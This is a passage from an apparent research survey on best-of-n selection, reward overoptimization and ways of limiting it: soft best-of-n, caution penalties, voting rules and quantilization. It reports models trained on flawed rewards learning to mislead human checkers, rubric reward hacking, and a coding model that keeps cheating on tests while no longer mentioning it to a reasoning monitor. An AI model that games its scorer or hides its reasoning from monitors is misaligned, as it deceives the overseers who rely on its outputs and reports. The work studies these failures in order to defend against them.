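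The share of wrong answers the checkers caught showed no clear trend with problem difficulty, although they rejected more of the correct answers on difficult problems. These results don't favour the explanation that strong models' errors are harder to catch because strong models fail on harder problems, where errors are harder to see.

The effect is large enough to change which generator is worth using. When GPT-4o filtered solutions from a 9-billion-parameter and a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the accuracy gap between the two models shrank by about three quarters. The smaller model made more errors, but more of them were easy to filter out. This resembles the three-type example, in which an unselected answer is far more likely to be wrong than a selected one, but its errors are easy to catch.

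These solutions were ordinary samples, though. Best-of-n selects from a generator's samples and does not make a weak generator strong. Whether the errors in the selected solutions resemble a strong model's errors depends on what the selector rewards. A selector that fails to detect invented premises will not filter out solutions that contain them, however strong the generator is.

Inspectors also have an advantage over selectors, because they need to examine only one output. The developer of a system that scores 100 candidates has a reason to use a selector that takes little compute, while the user can spend much more compute on checking the winner. In *RAudit*, Chang and Geng (2026) had two models judge the same responses. With GPT-4o as the judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet seemed to distinguish well between sound and unsound criticism of its answers. With GPT-5.2, a stronger judge that cost about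 17 times as much, Chang and Geng found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was giving in to pressure far more than it had seemed to be under GPT-4o.

Checking can be easier than solving, even for the model that made the mistake. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three leading models wrote solutions to very hard mathematics problems and then checked their own work step by step. The share of steps they judged correctly, according to human annotators, was consistently higher than the share they had written correctly. This shows that a model can catch some of its own errors, but a model with a small lead could still miss most of them. A checker that approved everything would judge exactly as many steps correctly as it had written correctly. If 80% of the steps are right, a checker that accepts all the correct ones and catches only a quarter of the wrong ones scores 85%.

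### What readers overlook

The evidence so far is about models, and people might miss quite different errors. Park and colleagues tested both on the same reasoning. They started with sound reasoning by GPT-4V about whether behaviour in a social situation was acceptable, and planted errors in most of it by leaving out a necessary step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail. Each of 800 people saw a picture, a short description of the situation, a model's verdict on the behaviour and the reasoning behind the verdict, and was asked whether the reasoning contained an error. Six models later did the same task.

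| Planted error | People who reported an error | Detection by the six models |
|---|---|---|
| Missing step | 39% | 30–68% |
| Contradiction | 69% | 70–94% |
| Invented detail | 66% | 50–88% |

About 16% of people reported an error when the reasoning was sound, so the 39% figure overstates their ability to detect missing steps. Repeated checking didn't solve the problem for models. When the researchers asked for five separate verdicts on each item in a smaller sample, all five checks caught every contradiction, but 58% of the missing steps went undetected in all five. Missing steps are harder to catch because, unlike contradictions, they leave no text for the checker to point to.

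The checker detected 31% of missing steps with a general prompt and 90% with a prompt that asked specifically about missing premises. With the specific prompt, however, it also reported errors in half of the sound reasoning.

People who missed an error agreed with the verdict and trusted the model almost as much as people who had seen sound reasoning. Confident wording also made people report errors less often (41% of the time, against 50% for cautious wording). Both figures appear to include cases where the reasoning was sound, so part of the difference could be fewer false alarms, although the effect was strongest for missing steps.

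These errors were planted rather than selected by a search. Moral judgements also have no answer key, and some readers may have thought a missing step was too obvious to state. Still, the results are concerning because tree search tends to return solutions with few steps. If some of those solutions are short because they skip a necessary step, the search has favoured the kind of error that both people and models find hardest to notice.

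A wrong explanation can also leave a reader worse off than no explanation. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to judge factual claims that other people had written to be hard to verify. Some saw only the claim, some also saw passages from Wikipedia, and some saw the claim with ChatGPT's explanation of why it was true or false.

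| What the reader saw | All claims | ChatGPT was right | ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 59% | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 73% | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% |

The percentages are the readers' accuracy. Overall, explanations helped readers as much as passages did and took one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But on the claims that ChatGPT got wrong, its explanations lowered readers' accuracy to below chance. Readers spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, which suggests they noticed nothing unusual. Many said afterwards that the explanation had looked convincing, especially when it quoted a source.

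ChatGPT wrote only one explanation per claim, so this study also involved no selection and doesn't test whether selection makes explanations more misleading. It does show that ordinary samples already contain many errors that convince people, so a selector that favours what convinces people would have many such errors to choose from. The readers with passages did better on those claims because they had information from outside the model's argument.

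### Evidence from training on human feedback

A direct test would take questions on which a single sample and a best-of-n winner are both wrong, and compare how often inspectors accept each answer. Few studies measure inspection after selection. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) made this comparison for training instead of selection in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually trains a generator to score highly on a reward model that imitates human ratings. The researchers trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. People then judged outputs from before and after the training, with three minutes for each story question and ten for each program. People judging story answers had the passage, and those judging programs could write tests and run the code.

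| Task and reward | Miss rate before | Miss rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model for the task | 41% | 65% |
| Story questions, general reward model | 47% | 70% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 30% | 48% |

Accuracy hardly changed, so the undetected share rose as well. The miss rates cover only questions that both versions got wrong, so their rise can't come from comparing different questions. The programmers also spent slightly more time on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. In another experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded models for true correctness. Those models' wrong answers misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward was responsible.

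Training made the models' arguments about the stories more legible and their programs less legible. The arguments were more consistent and used better-chosen or better-invented evidence, whereas the earlier models had sometimes begun by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. The programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, so the programmers relied on their own tests, which the programs often passed. People missed more errors in both tasks, so readability can't serve as a general measure of inspectability.

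Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the original study's code and found that the training software cut the stories so short that about 87% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward model never received the story. The generator therefore couldn't learn to answer correctly and could raise its score only by sounding correct. In the programming task, the software truncated roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code.

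Chandna and colleagues repeated the story task with the general reward model, using a newer generator and the full stories. Training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer rose while accuracy fell. With the newer generator but the old truncation, accuracy barely improved, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. They repeated no other setting and did not run the human study again.

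Their criticism makes the original result weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, but the result is still relevant to the argument about inspection. The scorer couldn't check correctness, so it had to reward plausibility, and the outputs it favoured also misled people who did have the passage, though they had only three minutes to search about 5,000 tokens. This supports the claim that human readers can miss the same errors as a scorer. But the evidence comes from training, in which the generator can learn new ways to persuade, whereas best-of-n can only choose from what the generator already writes.

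### More time and other methods

An inspector with more than a few minutes should do better, provided the extra time goes into something that could expose the error. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 people 48 questions each on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants saw GPT-4's answer, knowing that it was usually but not always correct, and then researched each question online for about 20 minutes. Half also received suggestions from GPT-4 on what to look up.

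Participants' confidence in GPT-4's answer rose after the research, even when the answer was wrong. It rose less in those cases, so the research had some value. But their final accuracy was 73–74%, while GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time, so accepting every answer would have worked just as well. The suggestions did not help. Many participants said they had found nothing that contradicted the answer and had taken this as support for it.

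The participants were not specialists, and most of them could not settle such difficult questions in 20 minutes. A lawyer or a surgeon might have recognised some of the wrong answers at once. The study shows that more time helps little when inspectors start from the system's answer and search for reasons to doubt it without knowing where to look. The outcome would be different if they could run a program on new inputs or redo a calculation from the beginning.

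If people trust a system more when it is usually right, a selector that raises accuracy may also make them check less carefully. That would raise the miss rate even if the errors themselves were no more convincing. Recchia and colleagues did not vary what participants believed about the model's accuracy, so their results don't show how large this effect would be.

### What the rejected candidates would have revealed

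In the version of the three-type example where convincing errors outscore correct answers, when best-of-8 returns a convincing error, at least one of the seven rejected candidates is correct 92% of the time. An inspector who saw all eight and caught the ordinary errors would then be left with solutions that looked acceptable but gave different answers, and would know that at least one was wrong. This conflict doesn't arise when a correct answer wins, because the set then contains no convincing errors. An inspector who sees only the winner therefore loses a nearly perfect warning of convincing errors.

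Disagreement alone would be much less informative, because 68% of samples are ordinary errors and almost every set of eight therefore contains wrong answers, even when the winner is right. The useful signal is a rejected solution that also passes inspection, and finding it requires reading up to eight solutions instead of one.

Si and colleagues found some evidence that seeing a rival case helps. Readers shown one ChatGPT argument that a claim was true and another that it was false relied less on wrong explanations, but they were no more accurate overall than readers given the Wikipedia passages.

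Rejected candidates can also falsely reassure a reader. If a selector had chosen the most common wrong answer to the AIME problem discussed earlier, a reader looking through the rest would have found more than a hundred solutions that agreed with it. The premise about hidden disagreement therefore applies mainly when the generator's errors vary between samples, rather than when it tends to repeat the same mistake.

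## Selecting outputs compared with training a model on the same score

A developer can use the same score to choose among a generator's outputs or to train the generator. Selection leaves the generator unchanged. Reinforcement learning adjusts the generator after each batch of scored outputs to make high-scoring ones more likely, and the adjusted generator writes the next batch. Wen and colleagues found that people missed more of a model's errors after it was trained on a flawed reward, but they did not test whether selecting with that reward would have a similar effect.

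### Limits on selection that training lacks

Best-of-n makes any output at most n times as likely as it is under the generator, and its divergence from the generator grows only with the logarithm of n. Suppose one sample in a million exploits a flaw in the scorer. Best-of-100 returns such a sample for at most one problem in 10,000, on average. Training on the same score can make the exploit the answer to every problem, because rewarding it makes it more likely to appear in later batches, where it is rewarded again. In the experiment by Tiwari and colleagues, the generator ended up answering every problem with the same empty sentence.

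Best-of-n also selects its reasoning from the generator's ordinary samples. If the generator normally writes its steps in plain language, the selected reasoning will usually be in plain language too, and a monitor tested on ordinary samples will have been tested on similar text.

RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* calls reinforcement learning "a very strong optimizer" that extracts all the available reward. It also distinguishes overoptimization from overfitting. An overfitted model does better on its training data and worse on new data, but the task is the same in both cases. In overoptimization, the score measures something different from the true objective, so testing on new problems won't reveal the damage if the developer scores them with the same reward model.

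These points favour selection, but they compare a small amount of selection with a large amount of training. *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is “good”*, a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that RLHF doesn't seem worse than generating 100 outputs and having another model pick the best. Selection may look safer partly because hardly anyone selects strongly enough to match a trained model's scores. Gao and colleagues found that both methods gave similar gold scores at a given proxy score, although training had moved the generator further from its starting point.

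### Whether training breaks useful correlations

Selecting for persuasiveness can improve accuracy when a generator's more persuasive samples are also more often true. In the discussion of the LessWrong post, critics of RLHF argued that training on the same score can break this correlation, while selection relies on it without changing it.

Suppose persuasiveness and truthfulness are both normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.6. The most persuasive of 1,000 samples averages 3.24 on persuasiveness and 0.6 × 3.24, or 1.94, on truthfulness. Training might reach the same persuasiveness just by teaching the generator a confident tone, which would leave average truthfulness at 0.

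Defenders of RLHF replied that developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the original generator. If $p(y)$ is the original probability of output $y$, $v(y)$ its score and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty, the ideal result of training is

$$\pi(y) \propto p(y)\,e^{v(y)/\beta}.$$

Like selection, training with a divergence penalty reweights the outputs that the generator already produces. In the example, it can raise average persuasiveness to 3.24, and truthfulness to 1.94 along with it, at a divergence of 5.2 nats. Raising persuasiveness by the same amount without changing truthfulness requires a divergence of 8.2 nats. The penalty is therefore smaller for the change that preserves the correlation between persuasiveness and truthfulness.

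Real training may not reach this ideal. A model may learn a confident tone more easily than the reweighted distribution, and a developer may set the penalty too low. The critics were unsure what changes training makes inside a model, so they identified a possible failure but did not show that it is common.

Even with the penalty, training depends on the size of the scores, while best-of-n uses only their ranking. Suppose ordinary outputs score between 0 and 10, and one output in a million scores 1,000 because of a flaw in the scorer. Under the formula, the flawed output receives at least half the probability unless $\beta$ is above about 72. At that setting, raising an ordinary output's score from 0 to 10 makes it only 1.15 times as likely, so training would achieve almost nothing. Limiting scores to between 0 and 1 solves this particular problem. With $\beta = 0.22$, no output can then become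 more than about 100 times as likely, which is roughly the limit for best-of-100.

### When selection is not milder

A limit of n times does little to prevent errors that are already common, such as the convincing errors in the three-type example. A strong generator may make fewer errors overall, but Zhou and colleagues found that checkers caught a smaller share of the errors it did make.

The generator has often already been trained with reinforcement learning, and selecting among its outputs then adds pressure towards the same kind of error. Suppose this training raised the share of outputs that are top-scoring convincing errors from 0.1% to 2%. Best-of-8 would then return such an error 15% of the time, up from 0.8% before the training.

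The LessWrong post argues that RLHF is probably safer than careful prompting because it can reach a given level of performance with a less capable model. A similar argument could favour training over selection if the less capable model's mistakes are easier to spot. But training can make those mistakes more persuasive, so the comparison depends on the task and the reward.

### Searching for the highest-rated plan

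In 2022, alignment researchers debated a broader argument about AI systems that search for the plan an evaluator rates highest. Any realistic evaluator will overrate some plans, and in a large enough space of plans, some will receive very high ratings because of the evaluator's mistakes. A system that aims only for the highest rating treats these plans as successes, and a more capable system will be better at finding them. A better evaluator may not solve the problem, because the system can improve too and may learn how the evaluator works.

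In this argument, a system that aims for a high score differs from one that aims for the result itself. A contractor who cares only about passing an inspection benefits from finding a fault the inspector overlooks. A contractor who wants the bridge to stand may also make mistakes, but gains nothing from fooling the inspector and has good reason to avoid fooling themselves. On this view, developers should try to build systems that aim for the result instead of trying to make an evaluator that no plan can fool.

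Critics object that building the second kind of system also requires good evaluation. If developers reward the wrong behaviour during training, they may produce a system with a slightly wrong goal, which it could pursue very effectively. The critics therefore think both approaches face the same problem of accurately judging what a capable system proposes. They add that an evaluator only needs to be right about the plans the system can find, not about every possible plan.

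Another objection is that searching for high-scoring plans may be too useful to give up, and systems that avoid it may lose to systems that don't. The proponents answer that picking the best of a few plans is different from aiming for the highest possible rating. A system that can reflect on its own planning could also avoid lines of thought likely to mislead it. Critics doubt this is reliable, since people who sincerely want the truth sometimes argue themselves into dangerous beliefs.

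In best-of-n, the generator's samples are not optimised to fool the selector, and the selector has to withstand only n of them, not the worst text anyone could write. The argument that selection favours persuasive errors applies more strongly when the generator is trained towards what the selector rewards, or when it can predict the selector's judgement and has an incentive to exploit it.

### When selected outputs become training data

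Selection becomes a form of training if the developer saves the chosen outputs and trains the generator to imitate them. If the imitation is perfect, a single sample from the new generator has the same distribution as a best-of-$n$ winner from the old one. A second round of selection and training would then be equivalent to best-of-$n^2$, and $k$ rounds to best-of-$n^k$. Four rounds of best-of-16 would therefore be equivalent to choosing from 65,536 original samples, although the system never draws more than 16 at a time.

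In the first version of the three-type example, where convincing errors outscore correct answers, repeated best-of-4 would have these results:

| Rounds of training | Equivalent selection | Accuracy of one sample |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 30% |
| 1 | Best-of-4 | 71% |
| 2 | Best-of-16 | 72% |
| 3 | Best-of-64 | 27% |
| 4 | Best-of-256 | 0.6% |

A developer who stopped after one round would see a large improvement, and a second round would still look harmless. Real imitation isn't perfect, so the decline could be slower. Training could also spread errors in a way that selection can't, because a generator trained on solutions that often skip a step may learn to skip steps on new problems. Checking the training examples against an answer key would remove wrong answers, but not right answers with bad reasoning.

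### Training on a checklist

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tracked how a scorer's mistakes accumulate during training. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer medical and science questions. Each question had a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for a good answer. A verifier model judged which criteria an answer met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. The verifier was GPT-4o-mini in one version of the experiment and the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B in another. Three leading models from different companies marked the same answers, but their marks were not used in training.

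Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria the verifier had newly credited. They counted a credit as wrong if all three reference models rejected it.

| Verifier | Wrong new credits, medicine | Wrong new credits, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

These percentages cover only new credits, so they don't mean that most of the total reward was undeserved. A verdict that changes between two checks is often borderline, and a weak verifier is least reliable on borderline cases. As real improvement slows, these changes will make up more of the new credits, which could explain part of the rise.

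Other results suggest that the weak verifier harmed training. The scores it gave kept rising after those from the reference models had levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate medical test with rubrics written by physicians, the model trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the stronger verifier kept improving. When the researchers repeated the medical experiment with the weak verifier and generators of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the share of new credits that were wrong rose by about as much as in the original experiment.

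The kinds of mistake the verifiers made hardly changed during training. They gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, inferred claims the answer never made, or accepted a related topic in place of the specific point. The stronger verifier made about a seventh as many mistakes, in nearly the same proportions. This suggests that training mostly made existing kinds of error more common, which selection can also do. But the error categories are broad, and the study included no best-of-n runs for comparison.

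A more accurate verifier did not fix problems with the rubrics. After medical training with GPT-OSS-120B, the reference models preferred the trained model's answers on 86% of questions when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's answers on 78% when they did not. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded answers for containing something, so adding material usually raised the score. The answers became longer and made more factual claims, including more wrong ones.

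Longer answers with more claims probably take longer to check, although Mahmoud and colleagues did not test inspectors. Best-of-n with the same rubrics would also favour long answers, but it could only choose from answers the original generator already writes.

Stopping the training early could have avoided some of the damage, but the weak verifier's score never showed when to stop. The researchers proposed a signal that needs no outside judge. They had the model write answers when given the rubric, then measured how much less probable those answers were under the same model without it. This gap narrows as the model's ordinary answers become more like those it writes with the rubric. In all four main runs, the gap was narrowest within 100 training steps of the reference models' highest score. The signal can help a developer decide when to stop, but it can't detect a problem that the rubric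 leaves out.

### Scoring the answer or the reasoning

In either method, the score can cover the final answer alone or the reasoning as well. When training rewards only the answer, the reasoning changes only as a side effect of improving the answer. When training also rewards the reasoning, it can favour reasoning that looks good to the grader. OpenAI researchers found in 2025 that penalising bad thoughts can teach a model to hide them while it continues to misbehave.

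Suppose a coding model cheats on its tests in 6% of samples, and its reasoning mentions the cheating in 5% of all samples but not in the other 1%. A monitor that reads the reasoning catches only the cases where the cheating is mentioned. If the system discards those and samples again, 1.05% of the programs it returns contain undetected cheating. If the developer instead trains the model against the monitor, and the model learns only to stop mentioning the cheating, that figure rises to 6%. The monitor flags none of the returned programs in either case, but cheating is almost six times as common in those from the trained model.

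Selection can still make silent cheating more common if cheating earns a high score. Suppose the system discards the openly cheating programs, draws eight from the rest and picks the one that scores highest on the tests. If silent cheats always score highest, the system returns a silent cheat 8% of the time, more than the original rate of open and silent cheating combined. This harm comes from selecting on the test score rather than from the monitor.

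OpenAI said in September 2026 that its graders do not see the reasoning during training. It also said that the monitorability of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, had decreased. Hiding the reasoning from graders therefore does not guarantee that it stays informative. OpenAI's statements don't establish whether the decrease is a side effect of rewarding answers or whether a stronger model needs to write down less of its work.

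### Whether selectors should ignore the reasoning too

Under OpenAI's rule, a selector would be given only the answer, so it couldn't distinguish a sound solution from one that is right by luck, like candidate D in the Jeff and Brad problem. For a proof, the user mainly wants the reasoning, so a selector has to evaluate it.

The main reason for the rule is also weaker for selectors. Choosing one sample doesn't train the generator to hide anything, so its next sample is as open as before. But a selector that reads the reasoning favours polished arguments and removes the openly bad ones that would have alerted an inspector. In the cheating example, the developer would see almost no sign that the model cheats in 6% of its samples unless the system recorded the discarded ones.

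Letting selectors read the reasoning therefore seems reasonable as long as the developer keeps the rejected candidates and doesn't train on the winners. If the winners become training data, a selector that rejects candidates for openly bad thoughts is indirectly grading the reasoning, and the generator may learn to leave those thoughts out. A developer who wants to keep reasoning ungraded would then have to choose training examples by their answers alone, even if a selector in the finished product reads the reasoning.

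## Selection rules that stop short of the highest score

An imperfect selector can still be useful if the system does not always return its top-ranked candidate. In the three-type example, 30% of candidates are correct answers, 68% are ordinary errors and 2% are convincing errors. In the version where convincing errors outscore correct answers, best-of-100 is right only 13% of the time, but other rules do much better with the same generator and selector.

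### Choosing n on labelled problems

The simplest remedy is to draw fewer candidates. A developer who has a set of outputs with both scores and correctness labels can estimate accuracy at every n from that one set. Khalaf and colleagues automate this in a method called HedgeTune. It replaces each score with its percentile $u$ among the generator's outputs. If $r(u)$ is the average true quality at percentile $u$, the average quality under best-of-n is

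$$\int_0^1 r(u)\,n u^{n-1}\,du,$$

and HedgeTune looks for the n at which this stops rising. In the example, $r(u)$ is 0 up to 0.68, 1 from there to 0.98, and 0 above that. The peak is at n = 8.07, so the developer would choose 8 and get 80.5% accuracy.

On GSM8K, stopping at the number of candidates (n) where accuracy peaked would have avoided the drop that Yu and colleagues saw with 512 candidates, and would have used less compute. Finding the peak takes many labelled outputs, because the errors that matter most are rare. In the example, a set of 100 labelled outputs has a 13% chance of containing no convincing error, in which case the developer would conclude that more candidates always help. The developer also has to use the same n for every problem, although the best n can differ greatly between problems.

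### Soft best-of-n

Soft best-of-n draws n candidates and then picks one at random, favouring high scores. Candidate $i$ wins with probability

$$\frac{e^{\lambda v_i}}{\sum_j e^{\lambda v_j}},$$

where $v_i$ is its score. At λ = 0 every candidate has the same chance, and as λ grows the rule approaches ordinary best-of-n.

In the Jeff and Brad problem, if the scorer gives candidate B 0.93 instead of 0.70, best-of-4 returns the wrong answer, while soft best-of-4 with λ = 5 still returns the right answer, 80, about 48% of the time. This protection against scoring errors reduces accuracy when the scorer is right. With the original scores, best-of-4 always returns 80, but the soft rule does so only 74% of the time.

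HedgeTune can also set λ. When the candidates in the pool are weighted by their chance of being selected, raising λ helps if higher-scoring candidates still tend to be better and hurts if they tend to be worse. The best λ is where score and true quality are uncorrelated on average.

Khalaf and colleagues tested this on 60,000 responses to a single summarisation prompt. They made the score equal to true quality except among the top-scoring responses, where a higher score meant lower quality. When the top 5% were misleading, tuned soft best-of-n beat ordinary best-of-n by about 10% in true quality once there were around 50 or more candidates. In a more realistic test, small reward models imitated the preferences of a larger one on 800 prompts. Tuning λ avoided the decline. Where the small model's preferences conflicted with the larger one's throughout, the best λ was zero, which means ignoring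 the scorer. Neither test involved mathematical reasoning.

These gains are measured against best-of-n with too many candidates, so a developer who has already tuned n gains less. In the three-type example with 100 candidates, if the rule uses percentiles as scores, the best λ gives about 78% accuracy, which is far above 13% but slightly below plain best-of-8.

The same paper proposes Best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number of candidates (one plus a Poisson-distributed number) and returns the one with the highest score. When the scores are percentiles, its output distribution is within 0.007 nats of the ideal result of training with a divergence penalty, so a developer can try different penalties without retraining the generator. In the three-type example, its best accuracy is also about 78%. Yu and colleagues consider its improvement over best-of-n limited, probably because best-of-n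 already stays close to the generator unless n is enormous.

### Penalising unfamiliar candidates

A large search tends to find unusual solutions that fool the reward model, so Yu and colleagues subtract a penalty for unfamiliarity from each solution's score. They call the method caution because it reverses curiosity, a reinforcement learning technique that rewards a system for finding unfamiliar situations.

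To measure unfamiliarity, they take the reward model's internal representation of a solution, $T(y)$, and train a small second network to predict it. The second network, $P$, sees only ordinary samples from the generator, so its predictions should be worse for unusual solutions. The system then returns the candidate with the highest

$$v(y) - \lambda\,\lVert P(y) - T(y)\rVert^2.$$

Training $P$ requires problems but not their answers, and computing the penalty takes about as much compute as scoring the candidate. The team trained $P$ only on GSM8K problems and tested it on three datasets. The table gives the peak accuracy, followed by the accuracy with 512 candidates.

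| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Reward model and penalty | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

The paper reports gains of 4.2% and 15.5% on GSM8K, but these are relative, and the second compares the new method's peak with the old method's result at 512 candidates. When both methods use 512 candidates, the gain is 9.6 percentage points. The method worked well over a range of penalty strengths, although finding that range takes some labelled problems. Predicting the features of a randomly initialised network instead of the reward model's gave much weaker results. A more accurate predictor was no better, apparently because it also predicted the unusual solutions well.

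On the two harder datasets, the system did best when it ignored the reward model and chose the most familiar-looking solution. This shows how poor the reward model was there, but it also leaves open what the penalty detects. In one of the paper's examples, the problem is to find the difference between the amounts of laundry Raymond and David do. Sarah does 400 pounds, four times as much as David, and Raymond does half as much as Sarah. The solution correctly gives David 100 pounds but halves that figure instead of Sarah's to get Raymond's, so it gets a difference of 50 pounds instead of 100. The reward model ranked this solution first of 1,000, and the penalty moved it down to 996th.

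The solution also left out the required marker before its final answer, and Yu and colleagues think this is probably why it looked unfamiliar. The arithmetic mistake may not have contributed to the penalty at all. If the grading program rejects answers without the marker, some of the measured gain comes from formatting. Caution works to the extent that convincing errors look unusual, and an arithmetic mistake like this one could easily appear in an ordinary-looking solution.

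### Voting among the winners

Even when best-of-n often returns a wrong answer, the right answer may still be its most common result. Rakhsha and colleagues use this in Majority of the Bests, which draws N candidates and scores each one once. It then draws many small pools of size m from those candidates, with replacement, takes the highest scorer in each pool, and returns the final answer that wins most often. Ten thousand pools are usually enough, and the resampling takes negligible compute because it needs no further model calls.

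The pools have to be smaller than the original set. If m = N, the top-scoring candidate appears in about 63% of the pools and wins each of those, so the method returns the same answer as best-of-N. Setting m to the square root of N works well, as does an automatic procedure from Rakhsha and colleagues.

In the three-type example, suppose all the ordinary errors give the same wrong answer and all the convincing errors give another. A plain vote over 100 candidates nearly always fails, because 68% of samples agree on a wrong answer. Majority of the Bests, with pools of ten, is right 99.6% of the time. Convincing errors win most of the pools only if they make up at least seven of the 100 candidates, which happens 0.4% of the time.

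Majority of the Bests can also be less accurate than a single best-of-10. If convincing errors make up 10% of the samples and ordinary errors 60%, a single best-of-10 is right about 34% of the time, because its pool sometimes happens to contain no convincing error. Majority of the Bests, with 100 candidates and pools of ten, is right only about 12% of the time, because it usually identifies the most common winner across pools, which in this case is a wrong answer.

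Rakhsha and colleagues compared the rules using 128 candidates in 30 combinations of dataset, generator and reward model, and their rule beat best-of-n in 25. The table shows three of the results on 500 competition problems.

| Generator and reward model | Best-of-128 | Majority vote | Weighted vote | Majority of the Bests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, ArmoRM | 51.6% | 60.7% | 62.9% | 62.9% |
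| Gemma 2 9B, ArmoRM | 52.2% | 52.9% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, GRM | 64.0% | 66.4% | 67.5% | 70.0% |

On these problems, the version with automatic pool sizes scored 2.5 to 11.4 points higher than best-of-n, but at most 2.5 points higher than weighted voting, which takes as little compute. Much of the benefit therefore comes from counting answers, which weighted voting also does.

In *Best-of-Majority*, Di, Ji and colleagues (2026) combine voting and scoring in the opposite order. Their rule discards answers that are rare among the samples, then picks the highest-scoring answer from the rest. In the three-type example, a 5% cut-off would remove the convincing errors if they make up 2% of a large sample. Di and colleagues prove that this rule, unlike best-of-n and majority voting, doesn't get worse as the number of samples grows. Its worst-case loss depends on how rare the right answer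 is and on any error in that answer's score.

The cut-off for a rule that discards rare answers must be lower than the share of samples that give the right answer, and the developer doesn't know that share. On the AIME problem discussed earlier, such a rule would have discarded the only correct solution.

### Picking at random from the top fraction

Jessica Taylor proposed quantilization in 2016 to limit the damage when a system's objective leaves out something that matters. The system ranks the generator's possible outputs by score and picks at random from the top fraction $q$ (the top tenth if $q = 0.1$), keeping the outputs' relative probabilities.

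The guarantee follows from how much the rule can raise any output's probability. Let $p(y)$ be the generator's probability of output $y$ and $Q(y)$ its probability after quantilization. Outputs below the cut-off get zero. Those above it share a total probability of $q$ under the generator, so dividing by $q$ makes their probabilities add up to 1. In either case $Q(y) \le p(y)/q$. If $c(y) \ge 0$ is the harm that output $y$ does, then

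$$\sum_y Q(y)\,c(y) \;\le\; \sum_y \frac{p(y)}{q}\,c(y) \;=\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_y p(y)\,c(y).$$

The expected harm is at most $1/q$ times that of a single sample from the generator. This bound holds regardless of which outputs are harmful or why they score well.

If each convincing error in the three-type example costs 1,000 dollars and other outputs do no harm, the average loss from a single sample is 20 dollars.

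| Rule | Correct | Average harm | Guaranteed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sample | 30% | $20 | $20 |
| Quantilization, q = 0.32 | 94% | $62.50 | $62.50 |
| Quantilization, q = 0.1 | 80% | $200 | $200 |
| Quantilization, q = 0.02 | 0% | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Best-of-100 | 13% | $867 | $2,000 |

At $q = 0.1$, the top tenth contains all the convincing errors (2% of samples), and correct answers make up the other 8%, so one pick in five is a convincing error. The harm equals the limit because every harmful output is in the top tenth. Best-of-n has a similar guarantee with n in place of $1/q$, but its limit rises with every extra candidate. Picking at random from the top ten of 100 candidates has a limit of ten times the generator's harm, and so does picking at random from the top 100 of 1,000.

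No rule with the same guarantee can achieve a higher average score. A rule that satisfies the limit for every possible kind of harm can't make any output more than $1/q$ times as likely, since that output might be the only harmful one. Under that restriction, a rule gets the highest average score by giving the highest-scoring outputs as much probability as the limit allows. *When to use quantilization* similarly describes the original setting as one where the part of the objective missing from the score can be any loss at all. If a developer knows more about the errors, for example that they tend to look unfamiliar, another rule may do better.

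*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applies quantilization to an agent that sees false rewards in some situations. The agent explores every situation, picks one at random from those whose observed reward passes a threshold, and stays there. Suppose 110 situations pass, of which 100 are truly good and ten only appear to be. An agent that goes to the highest observed reward may always end up in one of the ten, while the quantilizing agent does so about 9% of the time.

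The guarantee is relative to the generator, so it offers little protection if ordinary samples are already dangerous. MIRI, the research institute where Taylor worked, lists repeated decisions as another weakness. Tree search makes such decisions, and picking from the top tenth at each of eight steps can make a particular chain up to $10^8$ times as likely as it is under the generator alone. To keep the limit at ten for the whole chain, the search would have to pick from the top 75% at each step, discarding only the bottom quarter.

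### Work without labels or countable answers

Research plans and legal memos have no answer key and no answers that a program can count, so Majority of the Bests and Best-of-Majority can't be used unless the task can be reduced to a short answer. Quantilization can still be used, but someone has to choose $q$, and in the example the best choice depends on knowing that 32% of samples are either correct or convincing. The caution penalty can also be computed for any text, but Yu and colleagues tested it only on problems with known answers.

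Khalaf and colleagues suggest that a judge model or a more expensive reward model could supply the missing labels for tuning n or λ. This can work well even when the judge shares most of the selector's blind spots. Suppose the judge in the three-type example accepts three-quarters of the convincing errors and is otherwise right. Tuning against its verdicts gives n = 12 instead of 8, and true accuracy is still about 77%. But if the judge accepts all the convincing errors, measured accuracy keeps rising with n, and the developer has no reason to stop increasing it.

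### The errors that remain

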